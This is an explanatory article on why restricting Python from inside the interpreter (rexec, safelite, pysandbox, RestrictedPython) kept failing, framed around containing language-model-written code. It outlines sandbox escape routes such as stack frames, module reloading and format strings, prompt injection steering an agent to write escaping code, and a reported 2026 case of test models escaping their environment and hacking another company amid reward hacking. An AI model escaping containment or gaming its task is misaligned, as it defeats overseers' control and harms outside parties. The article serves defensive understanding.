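# Why restricting Python from inside Python keeps failing, and how model-written code is contained instead

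## What does it mean to restrict code from inside its own language?

An in-language restriction is a limit that an interpreter enforces on a program while running it, in the same process. Programmers have built such limits for Python since the 1990s, mostly by hiding dangerous functions from untrusted code, and others have kept finding ways around them. This used to matter mainly to people who ran plug-ins or scripts from strangers, but it matters to many more now that language models write Python and software runs it, often seconds later and without anyone reading it first.

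### What happens when Python code runs

Python code is text, which a processor cannot run directly. A program called the interpreter reads the text and carries it out. The standard interpreter, CPython, is written largely in C. According to the Python documentation's *Glossary*, it first compiles the text into an internal form called bytecode and then executes the bytecode.

The operating system treats a running Python interpreter as a process, which is a running program together with the resources the machine has assigned to it. According to the Python documentation, these resources include memory, file handles, sockets (the endpoints of network connections) and environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts, often including passwords or access keys). The operating system isolates processes from one another, but it doesn't isolate the threads within a process, which are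 separate strands of execution that can run side by side. Moving untrusted code into its own thread therefore protects nothing, because all the threads share all the process's resources.

A process can do arithmetic in its own memory, but to open a file or a network connection it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as the "fundamental interface" between an application and the kernel. Programmers rarely write system calls themselves. They call a library function, which makes the system call either directly or through other functions.

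Whether the kernel grants a request depends largely on whose process made it. According to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)*, every process carries numeric user IDs, which the kernel uses to determine what the process may do with files and other shared resources. Any process it starts gets copies of the same IDs. So a Python program normally has all the rights of the person who runs it. If Alice starts it, it can read or delete whatever she can. The kernel's check doesn't depend on which line of Python led to the system call, or on whether Alice, a colleague or a language model wrote that line.

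Inside the process, Python code reaches objects by name. A namespace is the set of names a piece of code can use directly, along with the objects they stand for. Python stores it as a dictionary, a table that maps each name to its object. When code inside a function uses a name, the interpreter looks among the function's own names, then those of any function around it, then the module's, and last in the built-in namespace, as the Python documentation's *Execution model* explains. The built-in namespace holds functions that every program can use without an import, including `open`, the usual way to access a file. Code gets nearly everything else by importing modules, which are roughly libraries. Python's standard library includes modules that only do mathematics and modules that can start new processes.

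### Ten lines for an average

Suppose someone gives a model a spreadsheet of sales figures and asks for the average of one column. The model writes ten lines of Python that import a library for tables, open the file, pick out the column, drop the empty cells, and print the average of the rest. The application passes the code to an interpreter and shows the user the result.

Ten different lines, in the same process, could do a good deal more:

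- read any other file the user can read, such as mail, contracts or saved keys, and change or delete whatever the user can change or delete
- copy the environment variables, with whatever passwords are in them
- open a network connection and send all of this somewhere
- start other programs, which inherit the user's rights
- use up the memory or fill the disk

None of this requires a flaw in Python. Ordinary programs do these things, and the harmless version already does some of them when it opens a file and imports a library. This makes the rule hard to write. "No file access" would also stop the code from computing the average. The developer wants something closer to "this file, for reading, and no other", but the permitted and forbidden acts both call `open` and differ in the arguments they pass to it.

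### Four points at which a rule can act

A developer who wants to allow the average and refuse the rest can step in at four points.

1. The instruction to the model. Before any code exists, the developer tells the model to use only the table library and to leave the network alone. If the model writes something else anyway, the instruction does nothing further to stop it.

2. The static check. The application inspects the ten lines before running them, either as plain text or as a syntax tree, the structured form into which a parser turns a program. It might refuse any program that imports a module outside an allow-list (a list of what is permitted, with all else refused) or one that uses a name on a deny-list (the reverse). The difficulty is that Python settles what many names refer to only while the program runs, so the check has to judge lines whose meaning is partly still open.

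3. The guard inside the interpreter. During the run, replacements stand in for the dangerous built-in functions, or extra code examines each import and each use of an object. A guard works with the actual objects, so it can tell one file name from another. It also lives in the same process, and often in the same memory, as the code it is guarding against.

4. The boundary around the process. The operating system, or virtual hardware, limits what the process as a whole can reach, for example by running it under an account with few rights or by filtering its system calls. How the Python code arrived at a request makes no difference here.

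The instruction, the static check and the guard are all in-language restrictions in a loose sense, because a developer can add any of them without setting up anything outside the application. Strictly, only the guard is one, since an instruction works on the model and a static check examines code before it runs, possibly on another machine. People confuse the three partly because one product often contains several of them. An import filter, which limits the modules a program may load, can be a static check on the import statements or a guard on the import machinery, and the two versions look the same in a list of features. They can fail for different reasons, though, so a broken guard is only indirect evidence about static checks, and even weaker evidence about instructions.

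### Three sources of harmful code

How good a restriction has to be depends on where the bad lines come from.

The most familiar source is plain error, as when a model that should delete its temporary files deletes the wrong folder. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and publishes a library for building code agents, lists this first in *Secure code execution*. It rates the risk as low but adds that people have seen models attempt dangerous commands while trying to help. Fairly crude restrictions work well against error because mistaken code calls the ordinary function by its ordinary name, and nobody is trying to get it past the restrictions. Even an instruction to the model may be enough most of the time. Neither prevents mistakes within the permitted bounds, such as overwriting the one file the code was allowed to write.

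In a prompt injection, an outsider places text where the model will read it, such as on a web page or in a cell of the sales spreadsheet, and the model follows it as an instruction. The model still writes the ten lines, but the outsider has in effect chosen what they do. The outsider can study the guard beforehand if its code is public, and can try again after failing, so flaws that no honest mistake would trigger now matter. One example is a flaw in Hugging Face's library, since patched, which has a CVE, a numbered public record of a known vulnerability. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) describes an incomplete check that allowed an escape, meaning that code gained access the restriction should have withheld. According to the record, the attack needed a prompt injection to make the agent write the code. The flaw's severity score is 7.6 out of 10.

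The third source is a model that breaks a rule because doing so helps it finish its task, not because it made a mistake or someone tricked it. Until recently this worry was largely theoretical. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack* (2026) reported that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and hacked another company. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the following month, discusses reward hacking (scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend) and difficult tasks that gave the models no safe way to stop. It makes little sense to rely on an instruction here, because the problem begins when the model doesn't follow one. A guard has to stop code written by a model that may be a very good programmer and that sees the result of every attempt.

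Hugging Face lists four sources of harmful code: model error, prompt injection, members of the public who misuse an agent open to them, and models that somebody tampered with before the developer downloaded them. For judging a restriction, public misuse is similar to prompt injection because an outsider decides what the code should do, though here the outsider types the request directly. A tampered model is rarer (Hugging Face calls the risk extremely low for well-known models from trusted providers), and it would produce deliberately harmful code without needing an outsider at the time. The most important distinction is between code that is harmful by accident and code that a person or model has shaped to get past the restriction.

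### Why let a model write programs at all?

A developer could avoid much of this by never running model-written code. In the older arrangement, the model picks one tool at a time from a fixed list by filling in a short structured form, usually in a text format called JSON, and the application controls what each tool does. Code agents are systems in which a language model acts by writing programs that other software runs. Developers who use them give up that control because code agents get more done.

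*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did the most to make the case for letting models act by writing code. It tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools in combination, with each model acting through Python, JSON or plain text in a fixed format. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, against 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and needed about two fewer rounds on average. Python had the best or joint-best success rate for 12 of the 17 models. However, one early Claude model did clearly better with JSON, and several small open models solved almost nothing in any format. These models are old, but Python's advantage grew with the strength of the model, which suggests that the case for code has not weakened since.

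The reasons are easy to see in the spreadsheet case. Code can loop over a thousand rows in one action, keep an intermediate result as a variable, and use libraries that already exist. It also produces error messages, which the model reads and uses to fix its next attempt. (The same habit is awkward for anyone writing a guard, since a refusal is an error message too.)

The other argument for having the model write code is cost. With single tool calls, every intermediate result passes through the model, and the developer pays for each token, the small unit of text that models read and write. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, an article about agents connected to large numbers of tools, gives an example in which token use falls from 150,000 to 2,000 when the agent writes code and loads only the tool descriptions it needs. This is one favourable example, not an average over real use. The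 article also acknowledges that running such code requires a secure environment with resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls do not need.

### Why keep the code in the same process?

Many developers would like to do without that environment. Their application is written in Python, so an interpreter is already running and can run ten more lines at once. *Monty*, published by Pydantic, a company that makes Python tools, gives timings for several kinds of sandbox (an enclosure for untrusted code). A fresh local Docker container (a group of processes with its own restricted view of the machine) takes 195 milliseconds to start and run a trivial sum, and a remote sandboxing service takes 1,500. Pydantic's own product, a small separate interpreter also called Monty, takes 0.8. The comparison somewhat favors Monty, because its figure is the time to fetch a ready worker from a pool,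 while the others start from nothing. A fifth of a second hardly matters when computing one average, since the model may have spent longer writing the code, but it starts to matter for an agent that runs hundreds of snippets or a service with thousands of users. The Monty documentation describes the aim as running model-written Python "inside your own process" without the cost, delay and complexity of a container.

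Hugging Face's local option is also easier to set up. It works as soon as the library is installed, while the company's safer options require Docker or an account with an outside provider.

Running code in the same process also makes it easier to share objects. If the application has already loaded the sales table into memory, the code can use it directly and leave its result as a variable for the next snippet. Sending the table to another process means converting it to bytes and back. The remote executors described in Hugging Face's *Python code executors* send variables as JSON by default and stop with an error when an object does not fit that format. Pickle, the more flexible alternative, is a Python format that can run arbitrary code when the receiving side loads it. Separating the processes more firmly makes sharing less convenient, and a guard inside the interpreter looks like a way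 to have both.

It also looks easier to build than it is. Python's built-in function `exec` runs text as a program and accepts a dictionary as that program's namespace. A developer can leave `open` and the other dangerous names out of the dictionary, and the code then seems unable to use them. According to *Restricted Execution*, a chapter in an old O'Reilly programming handbook, Python "makes it easy to impose appropriate restrictions on untrusted code". But the current entry for `exec` in the Python documentation's *Built-in functions* warns that replacing the built-ins can change which names are available, "but this is not a security mechanism", because the code can still reach all the built-ins.

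## How did earlier attempts to restrict Python from inside end?

The old handbook had a basis for its confidence, because Python came with its own tools for running untrusted code from the mid-1990s until 2003. After those tools failed, two programmers in turn tried to build something better. All three attempts ended in public, on the mailing list where Python's developers discuss the language. Most of the events can therefore be dated, often to the minute, and the people who built the tools explained at the time what they thought had gone wrong.

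### rexec and Bastion, 1996 to 2003

In the 1990s people expected untrusted code to arrive from web pages. In his documentation for Python 1.4, finished in October 1996, Python's creator Guido van Rossum described a hypothetical browser that accepts "applets", small pieces of Python code, from anywhere on the internet and runs them on the user's machine. One such browser, Grail, already existed and was written entirely in Python.

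A later edition of the Python documentation's chapter on restricted execution describes the design as a "padded cell". A trusted program, the supervisor, creates a cell with limited permissions and runs the untrusted code inside it. That code uses familiar names such as `open`, but the supervisor decides what they do. The supervisor's `open` might refuse to write, or treat a single folder as the whole disk. According to the chapter, untrusted code "cannot break out of its cell", though the developers avoided the name "safe-Python" because true safety is hard to define.

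A module called `rexec` created a restricted environment for running code. According to its reference page, Python's *rexec*, it withheld the built-in functions `open`, `reload` and `__import__`, but kept the rest because "by far the majority of built-in functions are harmless". For modules, the developers used an allow-list instead. Restricted code could import 18 of the modules compiled into the interpreter and use only 15 names from the operating-system module. A replacement for `open` let the code read any file but write none, unless the supervising program supplied a different rule.

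A companion module, Bastion, controlled access to objects that the supervisor shared with the restricted code. According to Python's *Bastion*, it wrapped each shared object and used a filter to check the name of every attribute (a value or function attached to an object) the code tried to access. The default filter blocked functions whose names begin with an underscore, which by convention marks a name as internal.

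These modules needed help from the interpreter because Python code can examine the objects it holds, an ability called introspection, and can often get from a harmless object to a dangerous one. The interpreter treated code as trusted only if it used the standard dictionary of built-ins. It refused all other code certain kinds of introspection, such as reading a function's global variables. Developers had to write each refusal into CPython for every kind of object that needed it.

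Holes in rexec turned up well before its end. In August 2002 someone reported that restricted code could escape by deleting its reference to the built-ins, which the interpreter relied on to recognise the code as restricted. Van Rossum (2002), in *Security hole in rexec?*, answered that the developers had known about this for a while, and added, "My recommendation is the same as always: don't trust rexec." His correspondent objected that the public documentation strongly implied that rexec could be trusted, since it described minor weaknesses in detail and left out this one. The correspondent proposed a warning, van Rossum agreed, and nearly the same words are still at the top of the rexec page.

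Python 2.2, released in December 2001, had introduced new-style classes as part of merging the interpreter's built-in types with the classes that programmers define. On 14 December 2002, Samuele Pedroni (2002) compared old-style and new-style classes in a short post, *known obvious thing or bug (rexec)?*. Restricted code that tried to change an old-style class got the error "classes are read-only in restricted mode", but the same code ran without error on a new-style class. Two days later, Pedroni explained that basically all the checks on old-style classes were missing for new-style ones.

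Van Rossum asked Pedroni whether his comparison, which was not yet an escape, offered a way out. He supposed that a fix would be simple but was still inclined to remove rexec, because "it's never going to be safe". He feared that someone would naively trust the security features to protect real data and suffer a break-in. He noted that Java's security had received far more scrutiny and still had holes. He also doubted that the core of Python would ever change slowly enough for developers to fix security problems faster than new code created them. Another developer replied that only a major change like the merging of types and classes had done damage so far, and that such changes would be rare. Van Rossum answered that this was only "as far as you know", and that "every change is a potential security hole".

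I think the most important part of this episode for later designs is Van Rossum's objection to the upkeep rexec required. That objection would have applied even if every known hole had been patched.

On 6 January 2003 van Rossum disabled both modules by adding a line to each that raised an error when a program tried to use it. His log message for the rexec commit (van Rossum, 2003) reads "Sabotage rexec.py. It is not safe since the new-style classes." In an announcement he copied to the developers' list in *Whither rexec?* (van Rossum, 2003), he cited reports of serious security problems starting with Python 2.2 and wrote, "We do not have the resources to fix these problems."

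The developers disagreed that same week about whether rexec's design was wrong or only lacked people to maintain it. Kevin Jacobs (2003), in *Whither rexec?*, called rexec brittle because small problems kept appearing. Martin von Löwis, whom Jacobs was answering, thought the approach was straightforward and could in principle impose any functional restriction on untrusted code. Both could be right, since a design can be sound in principle and still need more checks than volunteers will maintain.

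Losing rexec was a problem for the projects that had built on it. The database PostgreSQL relied on it to let ordinary database users write functions in Python. Without it, such a function could do anything on the machine that the database's own account could. In the May 2003 thread *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+*, one participant conceded that they would have to reclassify Python as an untrusted language, and regretted it because few administrators "want to give superuser access to their database users". The reply was that those administrators shouldn't trust rexec either, since there were quite a few known attacks. On a list for the 3D program Blender, Willian Germano (2003), in *Security and the rexec module*, passed on the notice that had replaced the official guide to rexec. According to the notice, nobody had ever exhaustively audited the module for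 security.

Python 3 removed both modules and the interpreter's restricted mode. In Python 2, restricted mode remained after the modules stopped working, and the next attempt built on it.

### safelite, February 2009

On 22 February 2009, van Rossum (2009), in *Reviving restricted mode?*, told Python's developers that he had received enthusiastic emails from someone who wanted to bring restricted mode back. The sender, a programmer known as Tav, wanted to let people run their own code inside his web application, which was to run on Google App Engine, a hosting service with an outer sandbox that already policed system calls. Tav only wanted an additional barrier between his own code and his users' code.

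Tav blamed rexec's failure on its use of classes and proposed building on functions instead. A Python function that keeps access to variables from where it was defined is called a closure. For example, trusted code that holds a password can give untrusted code a closure that returns only a scrambled version of it. The untrusted code can call the closure but should have no way to get the password. In a fifteen-minute demonstration of this case, Ivan Krstić showed restricted code failing to extract the password, and noted that it would have succeeded without Tav's changes.

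Tav took the object-capability model from E, a programming language designed around capabilities. In this model, a reference to an object (a capability) is itself the permission to use it, so code without the reference can't use the object. The model works in Python only if functions are opaque, which they normally aren't. Tav argued that the surviving restricted mode hid nearly everything that needed hiding. His six-line patch closed the remaining gaps, by his count two in Python 2.5 and a third in 2.6. He described it as "the absolute minimum that is needed to secure the Python interpreter".

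Löwis would not take his word for it. He thought the patch was harmless and possibly useful as a bug fix, but he wanted a design that explained which attributes Python must restrict and why, because the existing set looked arbitrary. Tav admitted that he had overstated the case. Benjamin Peterson asked whether the developers wanted to maintain such a guard as the language evolved, which was van Rossum's old worry. Pedroni, who was short of time, warned that there could be trouble where untrusted code calls trusted code, because Python objects can misrepresent their own type and redefine equality.

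The next day, Tav answered the doubts with a public challenge, which Brett Cannon quoted in his reply (*Challenge*, 2009). Tav had written a small module, safelite, that gave its user a tool for reading files. Anyone who wrote a file instead would win dinner and drinks. Crashing the interpreter or exhausting the machine's memory did not count.

Victor Stinner, a French programmer, was the first to break safelite, writing his file within 62 minutes of the challenge. The challenge is time-stamped 12:10 PM Pacific time in Cannon's reply, and the message that broke safelite is time-stamped 1:12 PM in the same time zone in a reply by van Rossum (2009), in *Challenge*. Tav had removed the function that can write files but had left the one that reloads modules, and reloading the built-ins restored the missing function. Both functions were on rexec's list of three in the 1990s.

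Van Rossum's first reaction was that Tav should have ruled out attacks that are trivial to fix. Two minutes later he took this back, because they needed to find the trivial ones too. Stinner rejected the distinction: "Any hole is enough to break a jail." Tav accepted that he owed the dinner, posted a version without the reloading function and asked people to keep trying.

Van Rossum and another participant got past one of safelite's checks by giving it a string-like object with its own definition of equality, a trick Pedroni had warned about a day earlier. Tav reported that someone else had replaced a built-in function that safelite's trusted code still used, and so obtained the real file object from that code. Van Rossum advised Tav to stop sharing built-ins between trusted and untrusted code. Tav held off, hoping to attract more interesting attacks, but changed his mind after another break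 through Python's warnings system. By the next afternoon, about 17 hours after the challenge began, safelite was at version 7 and trusted and untrusted code no longer shared built-ins.

Paul Cannon's break mattered most later. He used hand-made bytecode to obtain a traceback, the interpreter's record of an error. A traceback leads to stack frames, the interpreter's records of function calls in progress, and a frame gives access to its function's variables. Here the function was part of the trusted code. Tav saw two possible fixes, removing the built-in function that compiles text into bytecode or cutting the link from tracebacks to frames. The second would lengthen his patch from six lines to seven, and he was still happy with that.

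By 24 February Stinner thought the jail was clearly broken. He recommended starting from an empty namespace and adding only functions known to be safe. Tav (2009) disagreed in *Python jail*. He accepted that a real product should use an allow-list, but said that safelite existed only to test the function-based approach and that the bugs had been easy to fix. The night before, he had argued that this was a test of the capability model, not one implementation of it. He thought most of the breaks showed only that he had set up the environment badly, by letting unsafe references reach untrusted code.

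He had a point about the model, since none of the breaks refuted it. His practical claim that Python needed to hide a short list of attributes held up much less well, and within a day he had to add stack-frame attributes to the list. Without the kind of design Löwis had asked for, nobody could tell when the list would be complete.

Van Rossum noticed another problem with the test itself while trying to remember how rexec had failed. Another developer recalled a "death of 1,000 cuts", but Löwis replied that rexec had survived many cuts until "new-style classes hit an artery, and it bled to death". In the same exchange, van Rossum remembered that Pedroni's decisive attack had made the supervisor call one of its own functions with arguments that the restricted code supplied. This trick probably wouldn't work directly on safelite, which removed the dangerous attributes from the interpreter. Tav's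 proposed patch, however, would block those attributes only for restricted code. Trusted code could still use them, and so could an attacker who was able to steer it. The patch might therefore have been unsafe even if safelite had survived the challenge.

### pysandbox, 2010 to 2013

Stinner, who had broken safelite, went on to develop it further. In *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013), he recalled that safelite's quick defeat had not put him off, because he thought Tav had found something interesting and saw a real need for it. (He dates safelite to 2010, but the list's archive shows February 2009.) He added more protections and published pysandbox 1.0 in June 2010. According to Nick Coghlan, another Python developer, Stinner had proposed a replacement for rexec and Bastion and wanted to prove wrong the colleagues who told him it wouldn't work. Stinner later wrote that he had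 aimed to put pysandbox into CPython itself once it was safe and stable.

The design followed about half of the advice he had given Tav. Untrusted code ran in a new, empty namespace. Stinner (2011) explained in *Python jails* that he used an allow-list for built-in functions but a deny-list for object attributes. Objects that trusted code passed in became read-only views. The *pysandbox* project page lists what untrusted code could not examine, including function internals and the local variables in stack frames. It also warns that pysandbox sandboxed the Python namespace and did not isolate Python from the operating system.

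Stinner used pysandbox in a chat bot that ran whatever code people typed on a French Python help channel. He found that its main users were hackers trying to escape the sandbox.

About three months after the release, someone found that code in the sandbox could modify the dictionary that held its built-ins and so replace the sandbox's own functions. Stinner wanted to use a read-only dictionary, but CPython required an ordinary one, so he blocked the usual operations for removing entries from any dictionary. Just after this fix, someone found another operation that changed the same dictionary, and Stinner blocked that too.

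Seven months later, Stinner made another batch of changes. He dropped the time limit, which had no effect on long computations inside functions written in C. He blocked access to the list of classes that a class inherits from, because a known bug there could crash the interpreter, but a different bug forced him to allow access again in Python 2.5. He also hid functions' default arguments, although nobody had found a way to exploit them.

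In early 2012 Stinner tried to fix the dictionary problem at its source. In *PEP 416* (2012), a formal proposal to change Python, he asked for a dictionary type that cannot be modified. Someone told him that Python sandboxes "traditionally have not been secure" and that he should read the archives. Stinner replied, in *Add a frozendict builtin type* (2012), that he had read them and that pysandbox had no known vulnerability, but he conceded that it relied mostly on a deny-list, so anything missing from the list would be a vulnerability. Van Rossum rejected the proposal. According to LWN, a free-software news site, he did so partly because its purpose was a Python sandbox.

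The end came in the autumn of 2013, when participants in a security challenge targeting pysandbox found two holes in less than a day. One was in the built-in function that compiles text into bytecode. Python shows the offending line when it reports a syntax error, so an attacker could read any file on the disk, one line at a time. The other let an attacker follow an error's traceback through the stack frames to the global variables of the trusted code.

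Both features had played a part in Paul Cannon's attack on safelite four years earlier. Stinner had since blocked access to a frame's local variables, which Cannon had used, but not to its global ones. The compiling function is the more awkward case because it was on his allow-list, the stricter of his two lists. *pysandbox 1.5 released* (2012) names it among the functions that the new version allowed, along with the modules for mathematics and random numbers. An allow-list is safe only if its author knows everything that each function can do, and few people would look for a way to read files in a function that compiles text.

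Stinner fixed both holes in version 1.5.1 and began a redesign that ran the untrusted code in a separate process. This let him enforce a real time limit and a memory limit, and a crash in that code would not crash the whole application. But the redesign had to convert objects before passing them to the code, and errors inside the sandbox became harder to trace. He then stopped working on pysandbox, and on 12 November 2013 he told the developers' list that it was "broken by design". He wrote that several of the developers had tried to convince him of this before, but he had needed to experience it himself.

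He came to two conclusions, the first about security. He called the hole in the compiling function "the proof that it is not possible to put a sandbox in CPython", because blocking `open` is of little use if unrelated functions can reach the file system indirectly. An auditor of a security product wants as little code as possible to review, but auditing pysandbox meant reviewing the whole core of Python. Two of its directories alone held more than 126,000 lines of C, and one bug anywhere in them could be enough to break the sandbox.

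"Proof" is too strong a word for a hole that Stinner had already closed, but the hole does show how much a complete guard would have to cover. Josiah Carlson replied that pysandbox was broken, but that not every Python sandbox had to be. He argued that Stinner had made the work "whack-a-mole" by starting from a complete Python and removing things, and should instead have defined what was safe and exposed only that. Carlson added that anyone who did this would more or less end up writing a new implementation of Python, which for Stinner's purposes came close to agreeing with him.

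Stinner also concluded that pysandbox was useless in practice. This conclusion is more telling than his first because it would hold even if nobody found another hole. Each fix had also restricted honest programmers. Code in the sandbox could no longer delete a dictionary entry in the normal way, and trusted code outside it couldn't pass in arbitrary objects. Users couldn't switch off a protection that got in the way, because the sandbox needed all of them to be secure. Stinner wrote that pysandbox was no use for anything more complex than evaluating 1+(2*3). Even so, companies had asked him about using it on their websites, and Christian Tismer, a longtime Python developer, had been about to put it into production until he saw the flaws.

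### The replies, and what came after

Stinner asked where he should send his users instead. Coghlan replied that the only sandboxes he even remotely trusted were those provided by the underlying platform, such as Linux containers. He later said the developers' standard answer had long been "Use a subprocess and the OS provided process sandboxing facilities". The weakness of this approach was that these facilities differ between operating systems, so no single solution would work everywhere. That didn't trouble Van Rossum, who wrote that he didn't believe in portable security. He thought Stinner was courageous for declaring defeat, and wrote that "Negative results are also results, and they need to be published."

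Maciej Fijalkowski disagreed that a full Python and security were incompatible. He said the sandbox in PyPy, the alternative implementation he worked on, provided both. That sandbox runs the untrusted code in its own process and leaves the decisions to a trusted program outside that process, so it isn't a counterexample to Stinner. PyPy's documentation even refers readers to pysandbox for the reasons not to restrict the language itself.

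People kept trying despite the publicity. In August 2014 a programmer who was building a game, and wanted players to extend it in Python, defended an enlarged version of Tav's design on the same list. He had tested it with every exploit he could find online, and none had broken it. Stinner replied that it seemed to block almost everything, so he wasn't sure it was useful, and that each function the programmer allowed would increase the risk of a new hole. Coghlan (2014), in *Reviving restricted mode?*, explained that sandboxing is hard enough at the operating-system level, and that by removing rexec and Bastion, Python's developers had decided not to attempt the harder problem of doing it inside a process. He added that a sandbox that denies everything is relatively easy to build but also relatively useless, while granting any access can often give a program more than the sandbox's author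 intended. Two years later Jon Ribbens issued his own challenge to break a design that also inspects the program's text before running it.

The developers' advice now reflects their position. According to the Python Security notes, Python has no internal separation of privileges, and an attacker who can execute arbitrary Python code basically gets full access to the system. On the project page he archived in August 2019, Stinner tells visitors to "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite!"

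The times to the first break in the table below reflect how much attention attackers paid as well as how strong the guards were. Safelite was broken in about an hour, with the core developers watching and a dinner offered as the prize. Pysandbox lasted three months at first, but less than a day once a challenge targeted it specifically. The three attempts also had different standards for what counted as a break. Rexec let code read any file by default, and Tav's challenge for safelite counted only writing, whereas Stinner treated reading as a critical failure in pysandbox. The syntax-error hole that ended pysandbox therefore would not have counted as a break in Tav's 2009 challenge.

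| Attempt | Years | Design | Feature that defeated it | Time to first break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rexec and Bastion | 1996–2003 | Replaced or withheld built-ins, an allow-list of modules, wrapped objects and checks in the interpreter | New-style classes, which lacked the checks | No date on record; developers knew of holes by August 2002 |
| safelite | February 2009 | Closures as capabilities, with introspection attributes removed | Module reloading; later also shared built-ins, redefined equality and stack frames | 62 minutes |
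| pysandbox | 2010–2013 | Empty namespace, an allow-list for built-ins and a deny-list for attributes | Changes to the dictionary of built-ins; in 2013, error messages and stack frames | About three months; under a day in the 2013 challenge |

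## What in Python lets code get round a guard?

In each of the three failed attempts, language features such as new-style classes, module reloading, error messages and stack frames gave restricted code a way to get from objects it was allowed to hold to one it wasn't. These features have little else in common, but it is easier to see why this kept happening if we treat the interpreter's memory as a graph.

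### Memory as a graph

The objects in a running program form a graph. Each object is a node, and an edge is anything that lets code get from one object to another, such as an attribute, an entry in a list, the value a function returns, or the error a failed operation raises. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* describes a running program in much this way. Restricted code starts with the few objects its developer put in its namespace. It can follow any edge from those, and then any edge from the objects it reaches. The restriction holds only if no path, however long, leads to a forbidden object such as the function that opens files.

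Deleting a name from the namespace removes one reference to an object. The object stays in memory because trusted code in the same process still uses it, and all the other references to it remain.

Suppose the code starts at object 1 and is forbidden to reach object 6. Object 1 leads to objects 2, 3 and 4, and each of those leads to 6. Objects 3 and 4 also lead to 5, which leads to 6. That makes five routes from 1 to 6. If the developer finds only four of them, the code can still use the fifth.

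| Route | Edge the developer cuts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 → 6 | 2 → 6 | Closed |
| 1 → 3 → 6 | 3 → 6 | Closed |
| 1 → 4 → 6 | 4 → 6 | Closed |
| 1 → 3 → 5 → 6 | 3 → 5 | Closed |
| 1 → 4 → 5 → 6 | None | Open |

The code can still reach object 6, so the four cuts have only made its path one step longer. Cutting 5 → 6 would have closed both of the longer routes, but the developer would have had to know that object 5 mattered. A real interpreter holds many thousands of objects, and the edges between them change as the program runs.

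Graphs like this can be secure if code can gain a reference only through references it already has, a rule Miller and Shapiro phrase as "only connectivity begets connectivity". A developer can then work out the most that a piece of code could ever reach. To enforce this rule, the language has to prevent code from forging references, accessing another object's private state, or sharing changeable data outside the graph.

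Brett Cannon's design document for securing Python 2.5 lists nearly the same requirements and finds that Python meets only one of them, which is that code can't forge a reference. Python has no lasting private namespace, because the language tends to expose anything a programmer might find useful, and separate interpreters in one process share mutable objects. Cannon concluded that only code written in C could reliably hide a reference from Python code. Running the restricted code in a second interpreter inside the same process doesn't solve this, because each such interpreter still has the full power of the Python runtime, as a participant in *Extending subinterpreters with sandboxing capabilities* pointed out.

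Nearly all the escapes described so far relied on one of five things: types, the interpreter's own records, C code, trusted functions or memory errors.

### Types and the interpreter's records

A Python object can report its type, and a type can usually be used to make new objects of that type. In Python 2 this applied to files, so code that obtained the file type could open a file without the usual function. Types also record which types they derive from, and the most general type can list the types derived from it. Cannon noted in his design that this list covered every interpreter in the process. He planned to remove the function that produced it, which he had never seen used in real code, but the function was still there in 2009, when Tav tried to hide it. Cannon (2006), in *doc for new restricted execution design for Python*, reported that another developer thought hiding the file type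 from an interpreter was a losing battle, and Cannon said this was his one real worry.

The interpreter's own records are the second source. Each stack frame links to the frame of the function that called it, and further back along that chain is the trusted program that started the restricted code. Safelite and pysandbox both had holes of this kind. Cannon had listed frames among the possible ways back to the trusted side, and had added the frame of a generator with a question mark. (A generator is a function that pauses between one value and the next, so the interpreter has to keep its frame.)

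RestrictedPython, a tool from the Zope web framework, rewrites a program so that risky operations pass through guard functions. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-37271 Detail*, the tool did not check access to stack frames, which restricted code could reach through generators. Versions 5.3 and 6.1 fixed this flaw.

### C code that skips the guard

A guard written in Python can check only the operations that pass through it, but much of CPython is C code that reads objects directly. pysandbox could not use a read-only dictionary for its built-ins because, as Stinner found, the interpreter's main loop looked them up with its own C code.

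Text formatting caused the same problem for RestrictedPython. A Python format template can refer to an object's attribute, and the formatting code looked up the attribute without calling the guard. According to GCVE's *Restrictedpython*, a list of the tool's published vulnerabilities, all known versions were vulnerable when the flaw became public in August 2023. Stinner had already given this feature as an example to Jon Ribbens in 2016, when Ribbens was defending his own sandbox. Stinner said he had found it in a few minutes, but that it was not a full escape.

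Making all the C code consult a guard would take a lot of work. The Python Wiki has notes on a patch for a related idea called taint mode, which marks data from outsiders as untrusted and tracks it through the program. One developer called the patch huge, and another thought every function returning a Python object would need changing.

### The confused deputy

An escape can also go through a trusted function that works as its author intended. The standard example, which is older than Python, comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler that kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the administrators gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user didn't have permission to write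 to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

According to Hardy, the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using. This is why a program is called a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer rights gets it to misuse its own.

Any function that trusted code shares with restricted code can become a deputy, which uses rights the restricted code lacks on that code's behalf. Attackers read files in pysandbox through such a function, because it had the process's right to read files and the restricted code chose its arguments. Checking the arguments helps, but whoever writes the check has to foresee every harmful argument, including objects that misreport what they are.

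A large library can need many deputies, pieces of trusted code that use their own permissions on behalf of less trusted callers. For decades, Java had a built-in guard called the Security Manager, which checked whether the code behind a request had permission for it. OpenJDK's *JEP 486*, the proposal to disable it permanently, gives the example of a program that isn't allowed to read files but asks for the local time. Java's own time code then has to use its stronger permission to read the time-zone file. Oracle (2024) counted 1,200 methods that had to raise their privileges in this way. Permissions could also combine badly. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* notes that some allowed a series of safe operations whose overall effect was unsafe.

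### Memory errors

Types, frames and library functions give access to objects along edges that Python's developers put there. A memory error, a mistake in the C code, can create an edge they didn't intend. In a type confusion, for example, the interpreter treats memory that holds one type of object as if it held another. Unforgeable references, the one requirement on Cannon's list that Python met, therefore depend on the C code being correct.

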